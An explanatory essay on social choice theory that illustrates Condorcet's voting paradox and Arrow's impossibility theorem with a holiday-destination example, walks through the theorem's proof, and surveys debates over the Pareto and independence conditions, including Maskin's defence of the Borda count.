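# Social choice and the ethics of aggregating preferences

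## What is the problem of combining many people's preferences into one?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' views into a single ranking or decision. The members may be voters, jurors or the whole population of a country, and the inputs may be votes, preferences, judgements or facts about how well off the members are. *Social Choice Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the field as a cluster of models and results, with uses in economics, political science, philosophy and computer science. Much of the field grew out of the discovery that majority voting, the most obvious method, can leave a group with circular preferences.

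### The voting paradox

The philosopher Martin Peterson gives the example of three friends who want to spend the summer holiday together but disagree about where to go (*An Introduction to Decision Theory*, 2009, second edition 2017, chapter 13, "Social Choice Theory").

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan | Acapulco | Belize | Cape Cod |
| Joe | Belize | Cape Cod | Acapulco |
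| Nick | Cape Cod | Acapulco | Belize |

They all think voting is fair, so they vote on the destinations two at a time. Acapulco beats Belize two to one, with votes from Megan and Nick. Belize beats Cape Cod two to one, with votes from Megan and Joe. We would expect a person with those two preferences to prefer Acapulco to Cape Cod. But Cape Cod beats Acapulco two to one, with votes from Joe and Nick. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each friend can rank the three destinations in order. This is called the voting paradox, or Condorcet's paradox.

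Each of the three votes has a clear result, but together they don't settle where the friends should go. Whichever place the friends pick, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. Megan's best option is Acapulco, Joe's is Belize and Nick's is Cape Cod, but no option is best according to the group's preferences.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) explains the purpose of a group ranking by imagining a community that has to choose repeatedly among the same alternatives (disarmament, cold war and hot war), although some may be unavailable on a given occasion. A rational community, in the usual economic sense, would rank the alternatives once and then choose the highest one available each time. A cycle has no highest member, so this procedure cannot pick one when all three alternatives are available.

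Committees often avoid this problem without noticing it, by voting in rounds. If the friends first vote on Acapulco against Belize and then put the winner up against Cape Cod, they go to Cape Cod. If they begin with Belize against Cape Cod, they end up in Acapulco, and if they begin with Cape Cod against Acapulco, they end up in Belize. The destination left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda in effect chooses the holiday. Arrow thought the phenomenon appeared "in a pure form" in the United States Congress, which was then choosing between no federal aid to state education, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. The friends could also roll a die, but *Social Choice Theory* objects that the fall of a die does not explain why one destination is better than another.

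The difficulty also arises outside voting. The economist Nicholas Kaldor had proposed that society should choose state *x* over state *y* if the gainers under *x* could compensate the losers so that everyone was better off, even if nobody pays the compensation. Tibor Scitovszky showed that this test can favour *x* over *y* and *y* over *x* at the same time. Arrow compared this failure with the one in voting and asked whether they had a common source.

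### The basic terms

A *preference ordering* is one person's ranking of all the options, with ties allowed. It must be complete, meaning the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* is at least as good as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c*. Megan's list of Acapulco, Belize, Cape Cod is a preference ordering, and so is a ranking with Belize first and the other two tied. The group's circular ranking is complete but not transitive.

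A *profile* is the list of everyone's preference orderings, one per person, so the table above shows a single profile. Three options can be ranked in six ways without ties, so three people can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Twelve of them, or one in eighteen, lead to a majority cycle. If every profile is equally likely, the chance of a cycle grows with the number of voters and the number of options. But real electorates are not random draws, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. Arrow's point did not depend on how often cycles occur. A group that adopts a rule before it knows its members' preferences needs one that works for whatever those preferences turn out to be, unless it has some reason to exclude the troublesome profiles in advance.

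A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns every profile it accepts into one social ranking. Unattractive rules count too, such as "copy Megan's list" and "rank the destinations alphabetically, whatever anyone prefers". The definition in Arrow's 1950 paper also requires the social ranking to be complete and transitive. Later writers usually state this as a separate requirement, the *ordering condition*. On their usage, pairwise majority voting is a social welfare function that fails the ordering condition, as the holiday profile shows.

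A *majority winner* is an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes. Many authors call this a "Condorcet winner", and some of them also count an option that only ties. The friends have no majority winner. If Nick had put Acapulco above Cape Cod and left Belize last, Acapulco would have beaten both other options by two votes to one.

The *Borda count* gives each option points for the number of options ranked below it on each ballot, then adds up the points. With three destinations, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. On the original profile, each destination gets 3 points, so all three tie. Because the Borda count ranks options by their numerical totals, it can never produce a cycle.

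The Borda count can, however, overrule a majority. Suppose three of five friends rank Acapulco first, Belize second and Cape Cod third, while the other two rank Belize first, Cape Cod second and Acapulco third. Acapulco beats either rival by three votes to two, but Belize wins the Borda count with 7 points to Acapulco's 6 and Cape Cod's 2. That result is defensible, since nobody ranks Belize last and two people rank Acapulco last. But it also depends on Cape Cod, which is nobody's first choice. If Cape Cod is removed from the ballots, Acapulco wins the Borda count by 3 points to 2.

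### Rankings and utilities

Borda points come only from each voter's ranking, so they don't measure how much the voter wants each option. A voter who ranks Acapulco just above Belize gives it exactly one more point, whether she can hardly tell the two apart or would pay a month's wages for the difference.

An *ordinal* scale uses numbers only to show order. If Megan scores her destinations 3, 2 and 1 on such a scale, she could equally well write 100, 2 and 1. On an *interval* scale, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful too. For example, the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales have different zeros and different units, but on both, the step from 10°C to 20°C is twice the step from 20°C to 25°C.

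John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to use lotteries to put a person's preferences on an interval scale. We can set Megan's utility for Acapulco, her favourite, at 1 and for Cape Cod, her least favourite, at 0, then look for the lottery between those two that she considers exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Belize. If she needs a 90 per cent chance of Acapulco before she will give up Belize, her utility for Belize is 0.9; if a 20 per cent chance is enough, it is 0.2. Her ranking is the same either way, but in the first case Belize is nearly as good as Acapulco and in the second it is barely better than Cape Cod. These numbers, her *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*, are fixed only up to the choice of zero and unit. If *u* represents her preferences, so does *αu* + *β* for any positive number *α* and any number *β*.

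We can choose any unit for one person's utility without trouble, but the choice matters when we add utilities across people. Suppose Megan and Joe must choose between Acapulco and Belize. Megan assigns a utility of 1 to Acapulco and 0 to Belize, and Joe does the reverse, so the totals are equal. If we multiply Joe's numbers by ten, they represent his preferences exactly as well as before, but Belize now wins by 10 to 1. The sum has no meaning until we specify how a unit of Megan's utility compares with a unit of Joe's, and we cannot determine that by offering lotteries to each of them separately.

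Arrow concluded that a social welfare function should receive only people's rankings. In 1950 he assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics, and so that a person's ranking completely describes their tastes. He gave a further reason in a later book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), where he wrote that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. On this view, even if we could measure how strongly each friend feels, the measurements would be of no use, because we could not say how strong Megan's preference must be to outweigh Joe's opposite one.

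Many economists of the time shared these doubts and had retreated to a more modest standard, on which a state of society is optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Arrow agreed with the critics who thought this too weak to guide policy. For instance, abolishing an excise tax could leave everyone better off if the government also redistributed income in a suitable way. But there are many suitable ways, some better for one group and some for another, and the modest standard gives no basis for choosing among them. A government that has to pick one needs a ranking. Arrow therefore asked for a complete social ranking based only on individual rankings, which is a demanding requirement. Much of the later debate concerns whether he was right to exclude comparisons of welfare between persons.

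### Tastes, judgements and welfare

The formal definitions leave open what an individual ranking represents. Nick's list with Cape Cod at the top might record that he likes cold water. It might record his opinion that Cape Cod is the best choice for the three of them, perhaps because Megan is short of money and the flights to the other places are expensive. Or it might come from an outsider who knows Nick well and has ranked the destinations by how good a time he would have, which need not match what he asks for. A social welfare function treats the list the same way in all three cases, but the group's reasons for taking it into account are quite different in each.

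Arrow captured part of this difference by separating *tastes* from *values*. A person's tastes rank social states by what that person directly consumes in each, while values add general standards such as fairness. He did not think the line was sharp, since a neighbour's well-kept lawn gives much the same pleasure as one's own. But he held that values are what matters for social choice, and that markets respond only to tastes.

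A group can get the answer right when it votes on a matter of fact, but not when it votes on a matter of taste. Suppose that jurors err independently of each other and that each has the same chance of reaching the correct verdict, above one half but below certainty. The Marquis de Condorcet, the French thinker after whom the paradox is named, proved that a majority of such a jury is more likely to be right than any single juror, and that its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror has a 60 per cent chance of being right, three jurors reach a correct majority about 65 per cent of the time and 101 jurors about 98 per cent of the time. The result depends on the assumptions. If each juror is right less than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong, and if all the jurors follow the same few opinion leaders, adding jurors barely improves reliability. The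 theorem supports majority voting on whether the water at a resort is safe to drink, but not on whether cold water is pleasant, because that question has no correct answer.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people's preference rankings may not contain enough information to judge *welfare*, meaning how well people's lives go. In his view, someone who ranks states of society by how good they are, as a planner does, may also need to know things such as who is worse off than whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Arrow's use of rankings alone is easier to defend for elections than for this kind of evaluation.

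### From Condorcet to Arrow

People proposed both main voting methods long before anyone studied them mathematically. Ramon Llull suggested pairwise majority voting in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas Cusanus suggested a variant of the Borda count. The mathematical theory began in France, where Jean-Charles de Borda defended his points system in 1781 and Condorcet published his *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*, which contains his paradox and jury theorem, in 1785. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered some of their results in the nineteenth century, and the Scottish economist Duncan Black brought the work of all three to modern attention. These writers examined the merits of particular voting methods. In his 1950 paper and in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, first published in 1951, Arrow, still a graduate student, instead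 began with conditions that any acceptable method ought to meet and asked which methods meet them. He proved that with three or more options, no method meets them all.

Peterson covers the same topics in the same order in chapter 13: the social choice problem, Arrow's theorem, Sen on liberalism, and John Harsanyi's theorems in favour of utilitarianism. He extended the discussion of Arrow for the second edition. *Decision Theory and Social Ethics* (1978), an older collection edited by Gottinger and Leinfellner, covers many of the same topics at research level. It grew out of a conference in West Germany in June 1976 and has three parts: "Philosophy and Ethical Principles", "Social and Collective Choice Theory" and "Special Topics in Social Choice".

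## What does Arrow's theorem say, and why is it true?

According to Arrow's theorem, when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more options, no social welfare function meets all four of the following conditions.

- *Ordering*: for every possible profile, the social ranking is complete and transitive.
- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, society prefers *a* to *b*.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the social ranking of *a* and *b* depends only on how each person ranks *a* against *b*.
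- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no dictator, meaning no single person whose preference for one option over another always settles how society ranks the two, whatever the others prefer.

This is Peterson's version, which Michael Osborne summarises in slides also called *Social Choice Theory*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions because it treats accepting every profile and producing an ordering as separate requirements. Peterson's ordering condition includes both, and Sen (1999) also combines them in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*. Sen adds that the theorem assumes at least three options and a finite number of people, which he suggests is not especially unrealistic.

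### The reasons for the conditions

Arrow first defended the ordering condition as part of what it means for a community to choose rationally. The economist James Buchanan objected that this kind of rationality belongs to individuals, and that Arrow had simply transferred it to groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow gave a different reason in the second edition of his book (1963), which was that if the social ranking is transitive, the group's final choice doesn't depend on the path taken to it. The three friends choosing a holiday had no such ranking, so their destination depended on which two places they voted on first.

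The ordering condition also requires the rule to work for every possible profile. If we allow ties, there are 13 ways to rank three options, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Arrow showed that even if we know something about the people, such as that each cares only about their own consumption, this may not rule out any profiles. In his example, two people share ten units of each of two goods, and there are three ways to divide them. The first person gets 5 units of the first good and 1 of the second, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and the second person gets the rest. No division gives either person at least as much of both goods as another division does, so two entirely selfish people could each rank the three divisions in any order.

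The Pareto condition is the least controversial of the four. Arrow thought it "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". But it excludes some rules that people use, such as plurality rule, which ranks options by the number of first places they receive. If all three friends rank Acapulco first, Belize second and Cape Cod third, then Belize and Cape Cod tie because neither has any first places, even though everyone prefers Belize to Cape Cod.

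In his 1950 paper Arrow derived the Pareto condition from two others, together with independence, instead of assuming it. The first is that for any *x* and *y*, there is some profile on which society prefers *x* to *y*. The second is that an option never falls in the social ranking because people have come to like it more. Suppose we start from a profile on which society prefers *x* to *y*, and move *x* to the top of everyone's list. By the second condition, society must still prefer *x* to *y*. By independence, it must then prefer *x* to *y* on every other profile where everyone does.

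The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the earlier example, the five friends' scores put Belize ahead of Acapulco by 7 points to 6. If the two friends who ranked Belize first, Cape Cod second and Acapulco third move Cape Cod to the bottom of their lists, Acapulco's score rises to 8 and Belize's stays at 7. The group's ranking of Acapulco and Belize reverses even though none of the friends changed how they rank those two, which the independence condition forbids.

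Arrow argued for the independence condition by imagining an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their rankings. He said the officials should surely cross out the dead candidate's name and count the ballots without it, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this example seems not to fit the condition. A death removes an option and leaves everyone's preferences the same, whereas the condition compares cases in which the options stay the same and preferences change. Arrow later added that society cannot observe people's preferences about unavailable options. This is a reason to ignore those options, but the condition also requires ignoring what people think of a third option that is on the ballot, as Cape Cod was. Another argument, which Arrow did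 not make, is that rules that violate the condition give voters an incentive to misreport their preferences. The encyclopedia entry describes it as surprising that so little has been written in the condition's defence, given how much depends on it.

Arrow stated independence for choices from "a given set of alternatives", which could mean one particular set or any set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* explain that the theorem needs the condition to hold for every set. Each pair of options is a set, so the condition reduces to the pairwise version above.

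Non-dictatorship is a weak demand, because it excludes only rules under which one person's preferences always prevail. A rule could satisfy it without giving everyone influence, for example by letting Megan and Joe settle everything between them and ignoring Nick's list. Even under a dictator in this sense, other people's preferences can decide between two options when the dictator is indifferent between them.

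### The two-person case

Declaring a tie whenever people disagree avoids a dictator, but it can make society's preferences intransitive. Suppose only Megan and Joe are going on holiday. Megan ranks Acapulco first, Belize second and Cape Cod third, while Joe ranks Cape Cod first, Acapulco second and Belize third. Both prefer Acapulco to Belize, so by the Pareto condition society does too. They disagree about how Cape Cod compares with each of the other two, so it ties with both. But if Cape Cod is exactly as good as Acapulco and exactly as good as Belize, transitivity makes Acapulco exactly as good as Belize, which contradicts the preference they share.

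So there must be at least one pair of options on which the two people disagree and society sides with one of them. Arrow, who gave his 1950 proof for two people and three options, went through all six ordered pairs. He showed that a person who wins one such disagreement wins all of them, and is therefore a dictator.

### Decisive groups

The proof for larger societies follows the same pattern, but uses groups as well as individuals. A group is *decisive over* the pair (*x*, *y*) if society prefers *x* to *y* whenever everyone in the group does, whatever anyone else prefers. The order matters, since a group might be decisive over (*x*, *y*) but not over (*y*, *x*). A group that is decisive over every pair is called *decisive*. *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* (2020) credits the idea to Arrow's book.

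Two of the four conditions can be stated in terms of decisive groups. Under the Pareto condition, the group of all members is decisive, and under non-dictatorship, no group of one is. To prove the theorem, we start with everyone and show that we can keep removing people, with the remaining group still decisive, until only one person is left. Cato notes that most proofs do this in two steps. The *field-expansion lemma* shows that a group that is decisive over one pair of options is decisive over every pair, and the *group-contraction lemma* shows that every decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.

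### Power over one pair spreads to every pair

Suppose a group *D* is decisive over (*x*, *y*). We want to show that it is also decisive over any other pair (*a*, *b*).

Take a profile in which everyone in *D* ranks *a* first, then *x*, then *y*, then *b*. Everyone outside *D* ranks *a* over *x* and *y* over *b*, but they can rank *a* against *b* however they like. The rule has to accept this profile, because the ordering condition covers every profile. We can now work out the social ranking:

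1. Society prefers *a* to *x*, because everyone does (Pareto).
2. Society prefers *x* to *y*, because everyone in *D* does and *D* is decisive over that pair.
3. Society prefers *y* to *b*, because everyone does (Pareto).
4. Society therefore prefers *a* to *b* (transitivity, which is part of the ordering condition).

Independence extends this result beyond the profile we chose. The social ranking of *a* and *b* cannot depend on where people put *x* and *y*, and we assumed nothing about how people outside *D* rank *a* against *b*. Society must therefore prefer *a* to *b* whenever everyone in *D* does, which means that *D* is decisive over (*a*, *b*).

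The argument above assumes four different options, but it also works when the pairs overlap. To get from (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *b*), we leave *a* out of the profile, and to get from (*x*, *y*) to (*a*, *y*), we leave out *b*. Repeating these moves gets us to any pair. For example, we can get from (*x*, *y*) to its reverse, (*y*, *x*), by going through (*x*, *z*) and then (*y*, *z*). This step needs a third option, which is why the theorem requires at least three. With only two options, majority voting meets all four conditions.

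The lemma is surprising because independence alone would let the three friends decide between Acapulco and Belize in one way and between Belize and Cape Cod in another. Suppose they give Megan the right to insist on Acapulco over Belize, but no special say over Cape Cod. Megan ranks Acapulco first, Belize second and Cape Cod third, while Joe and Nick both rank Belize first, Cape Cod second and Acapulco third. Society prefers Acapulco to Belize because Megan insists on it, and Belize to Cape Cod because everyone agrees. By transitivity it prefers Acapulco to Cape Cod, although Joe and Nick both want the opposite. By independence, Megan will win whenever she prefers Acapulco to Cape Cod and the other two disagree, wherever the three of them rank Belize.

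The same reasoning works from a weaker assumption. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, a note that reproduces an earlier proof by Sen, Goldman (1998) calls a group *almost decisive* over (*x*, *y*) if society prefers *x* to *y* whenever everyone in the group does and everyone outside it prefers *y* to *x*. This is weaker than being decisive over the pair, because it leaves open what happens when some outsiders agree with the group or are indifferent. The four steps still work if we add to our profile that everyone outside *D* ranks *y* over *x*, because those outsiders can still rank *a* against *b* however they like. So a group that is almost decisive over one pair is decisive over every pair.

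### Every decisive group contains a smaller one

Now take a decisive group *D* with at least two members and split it into two parts, *D*1 and *D*2, with at least one person in each. Everyone in *D*1 ranks *x* over both *y* and *z*. Everyone in *D*2 ranks both *x* and *z* over *y*. We can fill in the rest of the profile like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
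| Everyone in *D*1 | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Everyone in *D*2 | *z* | *x* | *y* |
| Everyone outside *D* | *y* | *z* | *x* |

Everyone in *D* prefers *x* to *y*, and *D* is decisive, so society also prefers *x* to *y*. The social ranking is complete, so society either prefers *x* to *z* or ranks *z* at least as high as *x*.

Suppose society prefers *x* to *z*. Only the members of *D*1 share that preference, and everyone else prefers *z* to *x*. By independence, society will prefer *x* to *z* on any profile where people divide over the two in this way, so *D*1 is almost decisive over (*x*, *z*). By the field-expansion lemma, *D*1 is decisive.

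Suppose instead that society ranks *z* at least as high as *x*. Society prefers *x* to *y*, so by transitivity it prefers *z* to *y*. The members of *D*2 prefer *z* to *y*, and everyone else prefers *y* to *z*. By independence, *D*2 is almost decisive over (*z*, *y*), and by the field-expansion lemma it is decisive.

Either way, one of the two parts is decisive and smaller than *D*. The argument uses the Pareto condition only through the field-expansion lemma, whose proof relies on it twice.

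### From everyone to one person

By the Pareto condition, the whole group is decisive. Any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group, so we can repeat this step until we reach a decisive group of one. Each round removes at least one person, so a group of *n* people needs at most *n* − 1 rounds. The person left is a dictator, which violates non-dictatorship. No rule can therefore meet all four conditions.

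Suppose Megan, Joe and Nick have found a rule that meets the ordering, Pareto and independence conditions. The three together are decisive, so we split them into Joe on one side and Megan and Nick on the other. Joe ranks Acapulco first, Belize second and Cape Cod third. Megan and Nick both rank Cape Cod first, Acapulco second and Belize third. All three prefer Acapulco to Belize, so society does too. If the rule puts Acapulco above Cape Cod, Joe has won against both of his friends and is the dictator. If it doesn't, society ranks Cape Cod at least as high as Acapulco, and Acapulco above Belize, so it prefers Cape Cod to Belize. Only Megan and Nick have that preference, so they are a decisive group.

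In that case we go on to split Megan from Nick, using this profile:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan | Acapulco | Belize | Cape Cod |
| Joe | Belize | Cape Cod | Acapulco |
| Nick | Cape Cod | Acapulco | Belize |

This is the profile that produced the voting paradox. Megan and Nick are decisive together and both prefer Acapulco to Belize, so society does too. If the rule ranks Acapulco above Cape Cod, it follows Megan's preference against both of the others, so Megan is the dictator. If it doesn't, then society must prefer Cape Cod to Belize, which only Nick does, so Nick is the dictator.

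Majority voting avoids both outcomes by producing a cycle on this profile, which violates the ordering condition.

The argument fails at an earlier step for the Borda count, which violates independence. When we split Joe from the other two, the Borda count gives Acapulco and Cape Cod 4 points each and Belize 1, so Cape Cod beats Belize. If independence held, Cape Cod would beat Belize whenever Megan and Nick preferred Cape Cod and Joe preferred Belize. But suppose Joe ranks Belize first, Acapulco second and Cape Cod third, while Megan and Nick rank Cape Cod first, Belize second and Acapulco third. Then Cape Cod and Belize tie with 4 points each.

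The proof can't start for the rule "rank the destinations alphabetically", because even the whole group isn't decisive under that rule. Every step of the proof works for the rule "copy Megan's list", and the last step leaves Megan as the dictator. Each of these four rules breaks exactly one condition, so a rule can satisfy any three of the conditions, but not all four.

### What the theorem does not show

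Arrow's theorem implies that any rule that avoids both dictatorship and cycles must violate either the Pareto condition or independence. The Borda count, for example, has no dictator and never produces a cycle. Sen's remark to his Nobel audience that "only a dictatorship would avoid inconsistencies" is therefore too strong if taken literally, though he warned in a footnote that his presentation was informal. *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* also rejects the "almost Draconian" reading that we must suffer either a dictator or a paradox.

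Even a rule that violates the ordering condition can work well most of the time. Majority voting, for example, gives the three friends a cycle on only one in eighteen of their profiles without ties. But to prove that a rule violates the condition, we need only one profile on which it fails to produce an ordering.

The word "dictator" can also mislead. Nobody has to appoint the dictator, and the people who adopt a rule may not realise that it has one. In the example above, we didn't choose Joe, Megan or Nick in advance; the dictator's identity depended on how the rule ranked Acapulco and Cape Cod on two particular profiles. Once the rule is fixed, however, the same person is the dictator on every profile, so matching society's ranking on one occasion doesn't make someone a dictator. For example, if Megan and Joe both rank Acapulco first, Belize second and Cape Cod third, a majority vote will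 reproduce Megan's ranking simply because she is in the majority.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this further with the example of Zelig, a Woody Allen character who adopts the preferences of whoever is nearest to him. Suppose he sits on a three-person committee that decides by majority vote. Whenever he prefers one option to another, his neighbour does too, and the two of them form a majority. Society's preferences therefore always agree with his, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, even though he is only following his neighbour. The example works only because Zelig's habits rule out most profiles. If the rule has to accept every profile, there will be some in which the dictator prevails although everyone else disagrees with him, which is much more clearly objectionable.

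The political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. His conclusion depends on a premise beyond the mathematics, that any popular will would have to satisfy all four conditions, including independence, for which the defence is weak. Arrow called his conditions value judgments that people could question. The theorem also applies only to rules that use nothing but rankings, which excludes rules that compare how much different people stand to gain or lose.

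### Why the proof fails for infinite groups

The last stage of the proof relies on the group being finite. If there are infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, both lemmas still hold, so the whole group contains a smaller decisive group, which contains a smaller one, and so on. But we may never get down to one person. The decisive groups could be everyone, then everyone except person 1, then everyone except persons 1 and 2, and so on forever. Each of these groups has infinitely many members, and nobody belongs to all of them, because each person is left out at some step.

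In fact, there are rules for infinite groups that meet all four conditions. To construct one, we sort every possible group of people into "large" and "small" so that:

- a group is large exactly when the people outside it form a small group;
- any group that contains a large group is itself large;
- the people who belong to both of two large groups also form a large group;
- every group of one person is small.

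Society then counts *x* as at least as good as *y* whenever the people who think so form a large group. This ranking is complete, because either those people form a large group or the people who prefer *y* to *x* do. It is transitive, because if one large group thinks *x* at least as good as *y*, and another thinks *y* at least as good as *z*, then the people who belong to both groups think *x* at least as good as *z*, and they form a large group too. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, nobody thinks *y* is at least as good as *x*, so society prefers *x*. Independence holds because society's ranking of two options depends only on how people compare those two. There is no dictator, because a single person is always a small group and so loses when everyone else disagrees.

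We cannot sort the groups this way when there are finitely many people. If the only people were Megan, Joe and Nick, each person alone would be a small group, so "everyone except Megan", "everyone except Joe" and "everyone except Nick" would all be large. The people who belong to all three groups would then have to form a large group, but nobody belongs to all three. With infinitely many people, a suitable sorting exists, but the proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees the sorting exists without providing a way to construct it, so nobody could write down such a rule and use it to count votes.

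## Which of Arrow's conditions can be given up, and at what price?

A group with only two options can keep all of Arrow's conditions, because majority rule meets them. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is also the only way of choosing between two options that meets four other requirements, which the encyclopedia entry *Social Choice Theory* lists:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
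- *Anonymity*: if two people swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if an option is winning or tied and someone switches to it, it wins.

The proof is short when the number of voters is even. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the two sides are equal and everyone switches, the numbers stay the same, so neutrality requires a tie. Positive responsiveness then means that one extra vote for either side breaks the tie, and further votes for that side can't reverse the result. A similar argument covers odd numbers. Other rules fail at least one requirement, sometimes for good reason. A jury that needs a two-thirds majority to convict, and otherwise acquits, violates neutrality because it presumes that the defendant is innocent.

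Problems arise with three options because there are three pairs to compare, and a different majority can win each comparison. May's theorem supports majority rule for each pair taken alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the three results form a consistent ranking. Voting rules that agree on two options can also disagree on three. Suppose 34 per cent of voters rank *x* first, *y* second and *z* third, 33 per cent rank them *y*, *z*, *x*, and 33 per cent rank them *z*, *y*, *x*. Plurality rule elects *x*, although 66 per cent of voters rank it last. Pairwise majority voting and the Borda count both elect *y*.

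### The Pareto condition

Few people want to solve the problem by appointing a dictator. Giving up the Pareto condition achieves little more, since it allows rules such as ranking the options alphabetically or always reversing one chosen person's ranking.

A unanimous preference can still deserve little weight. Suppose each of two men would fight a duel only if he thought his chance of winning was above 60 per cent, and each puts his chance at 70 per cent. Both prefer to fight, but no single estimate of the odds could justify both preferences. *Social Choice Theory* points out that this example depends on uncertainty about the outcome, and that the condition is more plausible when people know what they are choosing. Sen's objection to the condition concerns individual rights and doesn't depend on mistaken beliefs.

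### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Almost all familiar rules for ranking three or more options violate independence. Osborne's slides on Peterson's chapter, *Social Choice Theory*, use two profiles to show what is at stake:

| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| U | *c*, *b*, *a* | *c*, *b*, *a* |
| V | *b*, *a*, *c* | *c*, *b*, *a* |
| W | *a*, *c*, *b* | *c*, *a*, *b* |

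Under the Borda count, each option gets 3 points in the first profile. In the second, *c* gets 6 points, *b* gets 2 and *a* gets 1. So *b* ties with *a* in the first profile and beats it in the second, even though no voter has changed how they rank *a* against *b*. U and V prefer *b* in both profiles, and W prefers *a* in both.

One objection to this is that it lets a third option decide a contest between two others. In AD 105, the Roman Senate had to decide whether to acquit a group of prisoners, banish them or put them to death. *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) retells the story from a letter by Pliny the Younger. Acquittal had the most supporters, though not a majority, so it would have won a plurality vote on all three proposals. But a senator who wanted a harsh punishment withdrew the proposal for the death penalty, its supporters moved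 to banishment, and banishment won easily.

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examines a similar case, Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022. Alaska used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. The Republican Nick Begich was eliminated first, and the Democrat Mary Peltola then beat the other Republican, Sarah Palin. But the ballots show that Begich would have beaten either of them head to head. If Palin had stayed out and voters had kept the same preferences, he would have won.

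The economist Eric Maskin accepts that a good rule should prevent such spoilers, but thinks independence is stronger than this requires. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he argues that where someone ranks a third option is evidence of how strongly they prefer one option to another. Suppose a person's utilities for three options are 10, 6 and 0, but we don't know which number belongs to which option. The gap between *a* and *b* is 10 if *c* ranks between them, 6 if *c* ranks first, and 4 if *c* ranks last. The same reasoning works for any three numbers, so learning that *c* is in the middle always raises our estimate of the gap. In the slides' example, W first ranked *c* between *a* and *b*, then moved it above both. On Maskin's argument, this gives us reason to think that W's preference for *a* over *b* is weaker in the second profile, which would justify letting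 *b* win.

Sen was less sure. In a passage that Pearce (2021) quotes in *Individual and Social Welfare*, he observed that many options can fit into a small interval of preference, while a large interval may happen to contain none. Suppose three of five friends prefer Acapulco to Belize and the other two prefer Belize. Someone then adds a third option, a slightly worse room at the same hotel in Belize. The three friends rank it last, and the other two rank it between Belize and Acapulco. Acapulco gets 6 points, Belize with the good room gets 7, and the worse room gets 2. Belize now wins, although adding the worse room gave us no information about how much anyone wants to go to Belize.

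Maskin's argument assumes that, before seeing the ballots, we can't tell the options apart. This assumption fails when two of the options are rooms in the same hotel. Maskin replies that a society usually chooses its voting rule long before it knows which options will come up, and at that stage it has no reason to treat them differently. This is a fair reason to expect positions to be informative on average, but a weaker one when the people who list the options know which rule the group will use.

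Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. Society must rank *a* and *b* the same way in two profiles if each person ranks them the same way and also puts the same number of options between them. This condition rules out plurality rule and instant-runoff voting, and prevents an option from spoiling an election by moving from the bottom of everyone's ballot to the top of some. It doesn't prevent the trick with the hotel room, which works by putting an option in the middle. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets the weaker condition along with universal domain, versions of May's other three requirements for more than two options, and two mild technical conditions. His proof assumes a continuum of infinitely many voters, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups.

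Pearce goes further and argues that a rational observer must violate independence. He imagines an outsider who knows everyone's rankings and judges which options are better for the group. Her judgements form a complete and transitive ranking, she follows unanimous preferences, and she treats everyone alike, so nobody is a dictator. By Arrow's theorem, her ranking of two options must sometimes depend on what people think of a third. Pearce concludes that independence excludes information that such an observer needs. He applies this to Arrow's example of an election winner who dies, arguing that voters' rankings of the other candidates against the winner may still help us choose the best survivor.

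An example that Pearce credits to Piotr Dworczak shows how informative preferences about a third option can be. King Solomon has to decide which of two women is a baby's mother, and he proposes cutting the baby in half. If the first woman would rather give the baby up than see it cut, while the second would rather see it cut than give it up, Solomon gives the baby to the first. If their attitudes to cutting the baby were reversed, he would give it to the second. Each woman wants the baby for herself in both cases, so his decision is plainly sensible even though it violates independence.

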